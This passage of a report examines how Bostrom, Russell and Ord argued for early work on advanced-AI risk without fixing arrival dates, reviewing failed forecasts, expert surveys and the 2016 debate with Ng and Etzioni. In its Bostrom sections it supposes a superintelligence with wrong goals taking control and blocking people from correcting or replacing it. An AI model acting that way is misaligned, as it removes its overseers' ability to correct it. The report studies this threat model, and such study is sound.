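# How Bostrom, Russell and Ord argued for preparing for advanced AI without saying when it would arrive

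## The three books, earlier AI forecasts and the expert surveys

Three academics discussed the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than people in widely read books: Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). All three argued that work on those dangers should begin at once, and admitted that nobody knew when such AI would arrive. This report uses "undated argument" to mean a case for preparing now that does not depend on a particular arrival date.

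Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University until it closed in 2024. In his book he describes several ways machines might come to outthink people and argues that a machine with badly chosen goals could take control before anyone could correct it. Russell, a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig. He traces the danger to the habit of giving machines fixed objectives, and proposes machines that stay unsure of what people want and learn it from how people behave. Ord, an Australian philosopher who also worked at Oxford, surveys existential risks in *The Precipice*, from asteroids to engineered pandemics. These are risks of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's long-term potential. Ord judged that the largest of them in the coming century was AI that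 pursues aims other than the ones people intend.

All three discussed when advanced AI might arrive. Russell wrote of about eighty years, Ord started from even odds within a century, and Bostrom thought the surveyed experts gave too little weight to late arrival. But they did not intend the case for preparing to depend on these estimates, and the field's forecasting history gave them good reason for caution.

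### Terms

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Some forecasters name one year. Others give a probability distribution over dates, such as a 10% chance that AI reaches that level by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. The median date is the year by which the forecaster puts the chance at 50%. Two people can share a median date of 2050 and still disagree sharply about 2030, with one thinking arrival by then is a real possibility and the other almost ruling it out. That disagreement may matter more than the shared median to anyone deciding when to start preparing.

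Comparing forecasts requires checking the level of ability each one refers to, as well as the year. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do nearly all the intellectual tasks people can do. Superintelligence, in Bostrom's definition, "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The surveys use the term HLMI. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) expanded it as "high-level machine intelligence", because they expected "human-level" to put off some of the people they were polling. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote "human-level machine intelligence" for the same thing. Both versions refer to AI that matches human workers, but each survey words the test differently, and the wording greatly affects the forecast dates.

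### Failed forecasts and the two AI winters

Artificial intelligence took its name from a proposal that John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues wrote in 1955 for a workshop at Dartmouth College the following summer. They started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". They set no date for a machine as capable as a person, but they thought ten people could make a significant advance on some of the main problems in one summer. The forecasts that followed were similarly confident.

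Within a decade, researchers were giving dates. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous online catalogue, lists the best-known examples. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field and later a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. The catalogue also lists as false a 1965 remark by the statistician I. J. Good, who thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Simon said flatly what would happen and was wrong, but it is too quick to call Good's remark false, because he gave only odds and an event with a 60% chance fails to happen four times in ten.

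An "AI winter" is a period in which funders and the public lose interest in AI after large hopes have failed. The first began in the mid-1970s. James Lighthill, a mathematician, told the British research council in 1973 that AI had delivered little of what its leaders had promised, and most British universities lost support for AI research. The American defence research agency also cut its spending on AI. The second winter began around 1987, when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed and companies discovered how much it cost to maintain expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules. By the time Bostrom was writing, a researcher who named a year for human-level AI was following others whose optimism had twice contributed to the field's loss of funding.

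The famous quotations give a lopsided picture of what researchers believed. Müller and Bostrom cite a 1972 poll by the British AI pioneer Donald Michie of 67 British and American computer scientists. Hardly any of them expected computers to show adult human intelligence within ten years, and the most common answer was more than fifty years. At a 2006 conference for Dartmouth's fiftieth anniversary, 123 people answered a question about the earliest date at which machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. About 41% said more than fifty years, and another 41% said never. Many experts had been cautious all along, but cautious forecasts are seldom remembered, and the prediction that machines will never reach human intelligence is no better tested than a prediction of when they will.

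*How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) was the most systematic review of past AI predictions before Bostrom's book. Stuart Armstrong worked at Bostrom's institute and Kaj Sotala at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group concerned with AI risk. Colleagues had collected 257 predictions about AI from the literature, going back to 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for a machine with abilities comparable to a person's. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year by which the forecaster thought such a machine 50% likely, if one was given.

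Experts had made 62 of these forecasts, and gaps of fifty years between them were common. About a third (21) put AI's arrival 16 to 25 years after the date of the forecast. Of the 33 forecasts by journalists, writers and other amateurs, 13 did the same, a slightly larger share. Armstrong and Sotala then looked at the 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed without AI arriving, and found much the same pattern. They also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", a standing joke that forecasters predict AI will arrive just before the end of their own lives, and found that it did not hold up. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death.

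Armstrong and Sotala report, without endorsing it, a plausible explanation for why forecasters favor dates about twenty years away. Such a date makes the forecaster's work relevant now, but nobody can check it until the forecaster's career is nearly over. If that is right, giving a date can protect forecasters from being held to a wrong prediction almost as well as giving none.

Armstrong and Sotala had a theoretical reason to expect poor forecasts. People become expert judges where they get quick feedback on their guesses, as chess players do, and forecasters of human-level AI had never had any. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress by "grind" from progress by insight. People estimate grind fairly well because it depends on known work and money. Insight is harder to predict, and mathematicians, for example, seldom said when they expected the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved,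 to be solved. Forecasters who extrapolated from faster computers to AI assumed that grind would be enough, and most never defended that assumption.

The study is limited because one person converted the forecasts into single years, the people in the database are self-selected, having chosen to publish a date, and 15 failed forecasts is a small sample. If experts and amateurs favour the same interval, that shows they guess in similar ways, but as Armstrong and Sotala concede, it doesn't settle whether the experts are wrong. They recommended much wider uncertainty around any date. This adds probability to early years as well as late ones, so it isn't a reason to think AI is far away, as people sometimes take the study to be.

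### The Müller and Bostrom survey

Collecting published forecasts favours people with something striking to publish, but a survey can also reach people who don't have such a forecast. In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and Vincent Müller, a philosopher who organised conferences on the theory of AI, sent a short questionnaire to four groups. They told the recipients that Bostrom would use the answers in his coming book.

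They defined HLMI as a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as "a typical human". They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption, and to say by what year they would see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% "probability for such HLMI to exist". For each probability, respondents chose a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked "never". The dates in the table are the medians of the years chosen, leaving out the "never" answers.

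| Group | Invited | Answered | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and Theory of AI conference, 2011 | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Two conferences on AGI, Oxford, 2012 | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited authors in AI | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
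| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The bottom row became the standard citation: 10% by 2022, 50% by 2040, 90% by 2075. These figures depend heavily on the people at the AGI conferences, who answered at the highest rate and supplied 72 of the 170 responses. They had come because they thought it sensible to work on general AI directly. Their median date for a 50% chance was 2040, while the other three groups gave 2048, 2050 and 2050. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only 29 of the 170 were leading experts by citation and that the largest group was the one most likely to favour an early date. The objection is fair, but on these figures correcting for it would move the 50% date by about ten years, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 153 years among individual answers.

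A second, less noticed weakness is that Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. Only 7 people ticked "never" for the 50% mark, so the 2040 figure barely depends on them, but 28 people, about one in six, ticked it for the 90% mark. Someone who says the probability of HLMI will never reach 90% is expressing strong doubt. Counting those 28 answers as later than any date would make the 2075 figure later, so the published figure makes the respondents look more confident than they were.

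Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, refused to answer the questionnaire, calling it biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom worried that other sceptics had stayed away for the same reason, so they picked 28 of the non-respondents at random and urged them by personal email to reply. The three who did gave no sign that non-respondents expected later dates than respondents, but three answers can't show much either way.

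The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and a 75% chance within thirty. The most cited authors gave lower estimates, at 5% and 50%. On average, respondents gave a 31% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI on humanity would be bad or extremely bad.

Müller and Bostrom said that they had wanted to gauge opinion and were not offering well-founded predictions. Their paper ends with two arguments for studying the effects of superintelligence. The first is that experts expect superintelligence within decades, so research should start. The second is weaker and doesn't depend on a date or on the survey results. They know of no compelling reason why progress should stop, and none why superintelligent systems should turn out good for humanity, so people had better investigate.

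### The 2016 survey and its two answers

In May and June 2016, a team led by Katja Grace, a researcher on AI forecasting, sent a survey to all 1,634 authors they could contact from the previous year's NIPS and ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). They left the topic out of the invitation to reduce self-selection by people with strong views, and they offered payment. The 352 people who replied (21%) differed little from the non-respondents in seniority, citations or country. The sample was better than the earlier pool, whose largest group came from AGI conferences, but it covered only machine learning and mostly academics.

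"When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?" defined HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Müller and Bostrom had asked only about machines that could do most professions at the level of a typical human. The combined forecast under the new definition gave a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by about 2061. Because the new definition requires machines to do more, the gap between 2061 and Müller and Bostrom's 2040 doesn't show that experts had become more cautious.

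The two dates are not even the same kind of average. Müller and Bostrom took the median of the years that people wrote down. Grace and colleagues had three points from each respondent, each pairing a year with a probability. They fitted a smooth curve F_i(t) to the three points, giving the probability that respondent i puts on arrival by year t, and then averaged the curves:

F(t) = (1/n) × [F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … + F_n(t)]

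The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%, which can differ from the median of the individual forecasters' dates. Suppose three people spread their probability evenly over the next 20, 80 and 400 years respectively. Their own median dates are 10, 40 and 200 years away, so the median of the three is 40 years, but the averaged curve reaches 50% after about 33 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement.

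The wording of the question made a much larger difference. Grace and colleagues asked a randomly chosen part of the sample a second version, about the "full automation of labor", the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% date for this was 122 years away, compared with 45 years for "every task".

These answers are inconsistent. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation that way too. Full automation therefore cannot come later than HLMI, and its probability by any given year should be at least as high. Yet the respondents put it 77 years later. No single person need have contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two versions. But the versions were assigned at random, so a difference in outlook between the two groups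 is an unlikely explanation.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), who report the later rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, say they do not know what accounts for the gap, but they mention differences between the two versions that might matter. People who got the occupations version first had to estimate when four particular jobs, including surgeon, would be automated, and to think of a job that would be among the last to go. That exercise may make full automation seem harder than it does when people consider "every task" in the abstract. Also, only the HLMI version told people to assume that science would continue without disruption.

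Smaller changes in wording also moved the dates. Half the respondents gave the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and half gave the probability that it would arrive by a given year. A forecaster with a settled view would give consistent answers to both questions. In the 2023 survey, the first group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, and the second group gave it a 50% chance within 34 years.

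Forecasts also varied with where respondents had studied. In 2016 those who had taken their first degree in Asia put the 50% date 30 years away, while those who had taken it in North America put it 74 years away. Respondents' seniority and number of citations did not predict their answers, although one would expect the most senior and most cited to lean one way if expertise made forecasts more accurate.

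Two questions in the same 2016 survey produced very different median dates. Experts expected human-level AI around 2061, but Grace and Sandkühler's team give 2136 for full automation. Either date can be quoted accurately, so anyone who cites one should at least give the definition behind it and mention the other. The gap also suggests that many respondents had no forecast in mind before the survey and formed one from whatever the question brought to their attention. On both questions, individuals disagreed by decades and the chance of early arrival was not negligible. The dates given a 10% chance were 9 years away for human-level AI and 20 for full automation. Even so, critics and defenders of the three books have argued mostly over the medians. Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, ran a rival poll later in 2016 in reply to Müller and Bostrom.

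### Later rounds

Grace's group repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with nearly identical questions. In 2023 they wrote to researchers from six publication venues instead of two.

| Round | Respondents | 50% date, every task (HLMI) | 50% date, every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Over the first six years, the forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation moved 28 years later. Then, in a little over a year that included the release of ChatGPT, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the full automation date moved 48 years earlier. In 2023, respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027.

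Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date for high-level machine intelligence came forward by thirteen years, but the dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a simple program from a specification, came forward by only one year on average. The larger shift probably reflects a change in respondents' general impression of AI, brought about by ChatGPT. In a separate follow-up in 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues (2022) resurveyed people from the 2016 sample and found that they expected many milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016.

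Grace ran a fourth round in 2024. In an October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods for AI Impacts, the research group behind it, she said that the results were coming soon. She saw little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable, but argued that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding. Early in 2026 the 2047 figure was still the latest from a large survey, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. They added that prediction markets and models based on computing power already pointed to the 2030s.

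The 2047 figure therefore records what researchers thought in October 2023 and should not be taken as their view in late 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute has newer figures from a panel of experts it questions every month. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here meant a commercial system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals on nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median date was 2050 if such agreement came at all, a condition that is easily dropped when the date is quoted. If the panel's medians are treated as one person's forecast, the unconditional chance of AGI reaches 50% somewhere in the later 2050s.

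The panel faced a different definition and question, and its members were underestimating progress at the time, which may be why its answer looks like little change since 2023, or even a step back. Their median forecast was that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, 80% of the time. One model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts, including his own, against eighteen months of results and found that AI experts had done better than the general public but had still underestimated progress.

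The forecasts furthest from the panel's come from specialists who build models of AI progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, 2027 would probably bring AI systems so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Automated AI research is a narrower milestone than HLMI, so the forecast does not contradict the panel outright, but its date is more than twenty years before the panel's median date for AGI.

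## Bostrom's Superintelligence (2014)

Bostrom had tried forecasting before, but in the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014) he wrote that it was no part of his argument that people were "on the threshold of a big breakthrough in artificial intelligence", or that anyone could predict with any precision when one might come. It seemed to him "somewhat likely" to come this century. A couple of early chapters would touch on timing, and the rest of the book would mostly deal with what happens afterwards. He wanted to refute what he called the null hypothesis, the view that people can safely ignore superintelligence for now. Rejecting that view takes much less than a forecast, though it takes some opinion about timing, because ignoring superintelligence would be reasonable enough if it were certain to be a thousand years away.

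### The 1998 paper

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, outlined "the case for believing" that machines more intelligent than people would exist by about 2033, the end of the first third of the twenty-first century. He started with hardware. The human brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses, which carry signals about 100 times a second at perhaps 5 bits a signal:

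10^11 × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17 operations per second

He treated this figure, rounded to 10^17, as an upper limit, because groups of neurons often fire together and duplicate each other's work. His lower figure, 10^14, came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had compared the human retina with programs that find edges in images. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Computers had to double in speed about 17.3 times (log2(2.5 × 10^17 / 1.5 × 10^12)) to reach the upper figure. That would take until 2015 if they doubled every 12 months and until 2024 if they doubled every 18. They would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008.

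He relied on neuroscience for the software. If researchers learned how the brain learns and how it is wired at birth, they could build a machine on the same principles and teach it much as people teach a child. He expected them to know enough in about fifteen years, which he called "a wild guess". He thought superintelligence would soon follow human-level machines, because those machines would help to design better ones. His date therefore depended as much on the guess as on the arithmetic. In Armstrong and Sotala's later terms, faster hardware was a matter of grind, but the neuroscience needed insight.

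Bostrom added four postscripts. In 2005 he noted that an IBM supercomputer had passed Moravec's figure, and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In 2008 he clarified that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and had not meant to deny that someone could also outline a case against. All things considered, he wrote, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. He named no event or argument that had changed his mind.

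The explanation is consistent with the early drafts. In version 1.1, dated December 1997, Bostrom (1997) already described the paper as an attempt "to outline the case", so he didn't add that wording later. Still, the paper argues mainly for one side and gives no overall probability, and a reader in 1998 could fairly have taken it as a forecast. Bostrom was more careful in a later *Futures* article. *When Machines Outsmart Humans* argued that machines as intelligent as people "might well appear" within fifty years, which was a weaker claim about an easier milestone and allowed more time.

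### Twenty years as a "sweet spot"

Bostrom opens the first chapter of *Superintelligence* by promising to "contemplate our ignorance about the timeline of future advances". He mentions the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that another jump in growth on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions would make the world economy double about every two weeks. But he says the case for taking machine intelligence seriously doesn't depend on such curve-fitting.

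Bostrom writes that in the 1940s people often expected machines with human-level general intelligence in some twenty years, and that the date has since been "receding at a rate of one year per year". He argues that twenty years is near enough to attract attention but far enough away to allow for a string of breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe. Shorter forecasts leave less room for imagination, because most technologies that will have a big impact within five or ten years are already in limited use, and those that will reshape the world within fifteen probably exist as laboratory prototypes. He adds that twenty years may also be about what remains of a typical forecaster's career, "bounding the reputational risk of a bold prediction".

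Armstrong and Sotala had reported a similar explanation without endorsing it. Bostrom proposes it himself, though only as a possibility, and doesn't discuss how it might apply to him. By this measure, the window he gave in 1998 was fairly risky for him, since he published it at 25 and will be 60 when it ends. A forecaster who gives no date takes even less risk than one who says twenty years.

Bostrom doesn't conclude from the failed forecasts that AI is impossible or far away. The pioneers underestimated the difficulty, but that doesn't establish how difficult the problem is. A problem that looks hopeless sometimes has a simple solution, though he thinks the reverse is probably more common. In an endnote, he says the record might suggest that researchers know less about timelines than they think, and that their estimates could be too early or too late.

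### Bostrom's changes to the survey

Bostrom advises taking the results of the survey he ran with Müller "with some grains of salt", because the samples were small and not necessarily representative. He compares them with published interviews, including one with Nils Nilsson, a veteran AI researcher and historian of the field. Nilsson put the chance of AI that could do about 80% of jobs at 10% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. Bostrom also quotes Nilsson's complaint that concern for respectability had made his colleagues timid. If Nilsson is right, some experts may have given later dates than they privately expected, or given no dates at all.

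Bostrom nevertheless thought the survey's medians "do not have enough probability mass on later arrival dates". The combined answers gave a 10% chance that HLMI would still not exist by 2075. He thought 10% was too low for that year "or even 2100", assuming that science continued without major disruption. He didn't name his own 90% date, but it must have been after 2100, at least 25 years later than the survey's. He didn't revise the 50% date. His correction also offsets some of the bias from leaving out the "never" answers.

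Bostrom thought a quick step from human-level AI to superintelligence was more likely than the surveyed experts did. He also expected the result to be either extremely good or extremely bad, with less chance of anything in between. Although he was less confident than the experts that human-level AI would come this century, he was more worried about how little time people would have once it did.

Bostrom gives no figures of his own for any of this, which fits poorly with the advice in another of his endnotes. That note says that experts in many fields are overconfident, so AI forecasters should spread their probability more widely. He warns that refusing to state explicit probabilities would "just hide" the problem of not knowing "from view", and that people's decisions would still depend on unstated guesses about the future. He partly follows this advice by saying which way the survey's distribution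 should move, but a reader can't work out Bostrom's own distribution from what he wrote.

Bostrom draws what he calls a "weak conclusion" from the survey, that it may be reasonable to believe human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has "a fairly sizeable chance of being developed by mid-century" and "a non-trivial chance of being developed considerably sooner or much later". He adds that superintelligence might follow fairly soon after, with outcomes that could include human extinction. He thinks that, at the very least, the topic deserves a closer look.

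Bostrom was more willing to give dates when he could see the steps ahead. Programs that play the board game Go had been improving by about one rank a year, and he wrote that at that rate they might beat the human world champion in about a decade. He was also confident that whole brain emulation, a computer copy of a particular human brain, was at least fifteen or twenty years away. Researchers would first need fast scanners, image-processing software and detailed models of neurons, and a working emulation of an insect's brain would show roughly how far they still had to go. The path to AI might have no such milestone. He wrote that researchers could seem lost in dense jungle until an unexpected breakthrough showed them the finishing line a few steps away. This is his best reason for not predicting when AI will arrive, and it applies equally to early and late forecasts.

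### What the argument needs

Bostrom begins the book with a fable about a flock of sparrows that decides to find an owl's egg and raise the owl as a helper. One sparrow wants to learn how to tame owls first, but the others say that finding an egg will be hard enough and fly off to search. Two or three stay behind to work on taming, afraid that the flock will return before they have finished. They don't know when the others will be back, and a forecast would help them little unless it showed that they had plenty of time.

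The book's argument has the same conditional form. If people build machines that surpass them in general intelligence, those machines could become very powerful, and humanity's fate would depend on them as the gorillas' fate now depends on humans. Controlling such a machine looks difficult. People would probably get only one attempt, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would stop them from replacing it or changing those goals. They must therefore solve the control problem before they build one. The argument is about the order of events, and a critic can dispute any of its steps without mentioning a year.

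In chapter 4 Bostrom separates two periods that discussions of AI often run together: the time until a machine reaches human level, and the time from there to superintelligence, which he calls the takeoff. Someone could have no opinion about the first period, he points out, and still have a strong view that the second will be short. He describes the second with a simple relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

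Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Suppose recalcitrance R stays constant. A fixed human team would then add a fixed amount of intelligence each year. Once the system does most of the work on itself, the effort is proportional to its own intelligence I, so intelligence grows at a rate of cI/R for some constant c. This growth is exponential, with a doubling time of 0.69 × R/c. The relation describes growth after the takeoff begins and would be the same in 2030 or 2130.

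The speed of the takeoff matters more to the case for early preparation than the arrival date does. Bostrom expects that a slow takeoff, lasting decades or centuries, would give people time to test different approaches, and that better solutions would make most earlier preparations obsolete. In a fast takeoff, lasting minutes, hours or days, "humanity's fate essentially depends on preparations previously put in place". A moderate takeoff, lasting months or years, would give people some chance to respond, but not to develop new safeguards. He argues that a slow takeoff is improbable. If he is wrong, much of the work he wants done early could wait, even if human-level AI were close.

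*Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage's (2015) review for *Futures*, collects several critics' objections to this part of the argument. Hanson held that intelligence is a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so no single project could improve it much faster than the rest of the world. Katja Grace, who later ran the large surveys of AI researchers, found surprisingly little evidence that a technology advances faster when more money goes into it, which casts doubt on Bostrom's link between effort and progress. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suggested that growing complexity might stall AI at about the human level. Brundage concluded that Bostrom had shown an intelligence explosion to be a possibility worth researching but had not settled the matter.

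### Time as preparation

Late in the book, Bostrom asks whether people should want superintelligence sooner or later. If it came early, it could protect humanity from other dangers, such as asteroids, pandemics and advanced nanotechnology. But a later arrival would leave more time to work on control, which researchers had only recently recognised as a problem. He calls this "a very strong consideration against extremely early arrival dates".

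Bostrom then distinguishes a state risk, which grows with the time spent exposed to it, from a step risk, which comes with a single transition. A soldier with his head above the parapet faces a state risk, while crossing a minefield is a step risk, and running twice as fast doesn't halve it. The creation of superintelligence might be a step risk. If so, Bostrom writes, the number of years before it "may not matter much per se". People's preparedness by then may matter, including how far work on the control problem has advanced and how skilled the people who have to apply it are.

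Bostrom similarly calls a problem urgent if people need its solution before the intelligence explosion. But people could need a solution before an event three centuries away and still leave the work to later generations. To show that the work should start now, Bostrom needs some reason to think that it will take long or that waiting will do some harm. He suggests that work on the control problem might keep producing progress for a century or more if the problem turns out to be very difficult. He also thinks that early gains in understanding and in the number of capable people could compound. And in chapter 1 he says that people should examine the prospect of an intelligence explosion with the utmost seriousness even if it had only "a moderately small probability". With these points the argument doesn't need a median date, but it still needs a real chance that AI will arrive before the work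 is finished, and the weak conclusion supplies one.

Bostrom's recommendations are modest enough to suit this uncertainty about timing. He gives priority to strategic analysis, meaning a search for considerations that could overturn current plans, and to building a network of thoughtful donors and researchers. Both would be useful whether AI came early or late. He also favours technical work on control, but says that putting safety methods into practice is "not so relevant today". He suggests that AI researchers could promise to take more precautions if superintelligence began to look more imminent.

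Bostrom can't avoid dates on the narrower question of whether to speed up research on emulating human minds. Some people wanted to do this because they hoped emulations would be safer than AI. Bostrom reasons that emulation is at least fifteen or twenty years away, so speeding it up could help mainly if AI comes comparatively late. A funder would therefore need to estimate when each will arrive. He thinks these estimates are probably too uncertain for the point to carry much weight, and he makes no firm recommendation. An argument without dates can support starting work now, but it is much less useful for choosing between projects that take different lengths of time.

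### The children and the bomb

In the last pages, Bostrom drops the calm tone of the preface and compares humans facing an intelligence explosion to small children playing with a bomb. He writes that "we have little idea when the detonation will occur", but that they can hear "a faint ticking sound" if they hold the device to an ear. A sensible child would put it down and fetch an adult, he says, but there are many children, each with a separate trigger, and no adult is in sight. On the next page he says that the explosion "might still be many decades off".

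The image of the ticking bomb is consistent with the rest of the book about how little people know, since nobody in it can read the timer. But ticking bombs in stories go off soon, and a reader who remembers the ticking may well forget that the wait could last decades. The triggers fit Bostrom's argument better than the timer. If a developer sets off the explosion, its date depends on what many people decide to do, which is another reason nobody can predict it.

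### How early readers took it

Within months of the book, Bostrom (2014) wrote in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that he didn't "have any strong opinion" about how long advanced AI would take, contrary to what some reviewers seemed to believe. He said people talked as if the only possible views were that machines would never live up to the hype and that true AI was just around the corner. He cited a 50% chance of HLMI by 2050, which was the median estimate of the most cited authors in his survey and ten years later than the combined figure in the book. He said this didn't seem "entirely crazy", but that HLMI could come much sooner or very much later. He argued that people should use the time available, "be it long or short", to work on the control problem.

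Some readers separated the argument from a date. Yale Scientific's *Book Review* (2015) opens with researchers switching on the first artificial intelligence in 2114. The reviewer thought it worth asking what they should do next, even though that year was a century away. Brundage found Bostrom's treatment of expert opinion "notably clear and level-headed". He complained that many newspaper and magazine pieces missed a key point of the book when they tried to debunk worries about AI by listing what current systems couldn't do. He wrote that even if advanced AI was decades or more away, keeping it safe was a large enough challenge to justify serious research at once.

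The most detailed early discussion of the forecasts took place in a weekly online reading group. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, the notes and comments for its September 2014 session on forecasting, compares survey responses with dates that people had chosen to publish. For similar groups of people, the survey dates were between 0 and 23 years later, as one would expect if people who think AI will arrive soon are more likely to say so. The notes also describe a small poll in which Hanson asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in twenty years. A common answer was 5%. According to the notes, such answers put human-level ability about two hundred years away, far later than the surveys did. This lends some support to Bostrom's view that late arrival dates needed more weight than the surveys gave them.

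One member of the group asked which date would serve a forecaster best if truth didn't matter, and whether that date really was twenty years away. Another compared AI forecasters with economists, who also want attention and a defensible position but seldom look more than five years ahead. Economists can make many short forecasts and draw attention to the ones that came true. The comparison weakens the career explanation, because the same motives lead economists to forecast much less far ahead. A third doubted that AI researchers were the right people to ask, since being good at baking cakes doesn't make someone good at predicting the future of the cake industry.

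AI researchers were often less receptive. According to *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, many prominent researchers thought his basic views implausible or a distraction from the technology's near-term benefits and moral problems, not least because AI systems could then barely guide a robot to open a door. These limits were evidence that superintelligence was not imminent, but Bostrom had never claimed that it was. To rebut his argument, a critic would also have to show that superintelligence was far enough away for work on control to wait.

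## The 2016 dispute over whether superintelligence was too distant to matter

Two prominent AI researchers argued that work on controlling advanced AI could wait. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, compared worrying about hostile AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Oren Etzioni polled senior researchers on when superintelligence would arrive and published the results as a rebuttal of Bostrom. Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied to Etzioni.

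### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng was using the comparison by 27 February 2015, when Robohub linked to *The case against killer robots*, an interview he gave the news site Fusion that is now on Jezebel. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, he said, but that was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that".

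Ng repeated the comparison a year later, on 9 March 2016, at Structure Data, a technology conference in San Francisco. According to Fortune (2016), he said, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." He didn't mind other people forming committees on the subject, but he didn't want to sit on one. Bostrom's book isn't about killer robots, but Ng made the same comparison with "evil superintelligence" in his Quora answer, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, adding that nobody had even landed on Mars yet.

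Ng claimed that the danger is very distant and that nobody can do useful work on it yet. The second claim is the better objection, because it could be true even if superintelligence were only thirty years away. Bostrom had conceded part of it, since he thought it was too early to put safety methods into practice. Ng was no more definite than Bostrom about when superintelligence would arrive. He said "I don't know" when choosing between hundreds and thousands of years, and he gave no reason for ruling out decades.

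The comparison also assumes that the problem would develop slowly. A Martian colony would fill up over generations, so the settlers could see the population growing and respond. Bostrom worried about a takeoff too fast for people to develop safeguards once it had begun. Someone who expects a slow takeoff can reasonably accept Ng's comparison, but the comparison gives no reason to expect one.

Supporters of early work had already explained why their case didn't depend on HLMI arriving soon. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two of them wrote that they expected HLMI later than AI scientists tended to. They still wanted research to begin because they thought a good outcome would probably take several decades of research and coordination, as with climate change. By that reasoning, research could have waited if Ng was right that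 HLMI was centuries away, but a delay of 25 or 30 years would not have been enough to justify waiting.

### Etzioni's poll

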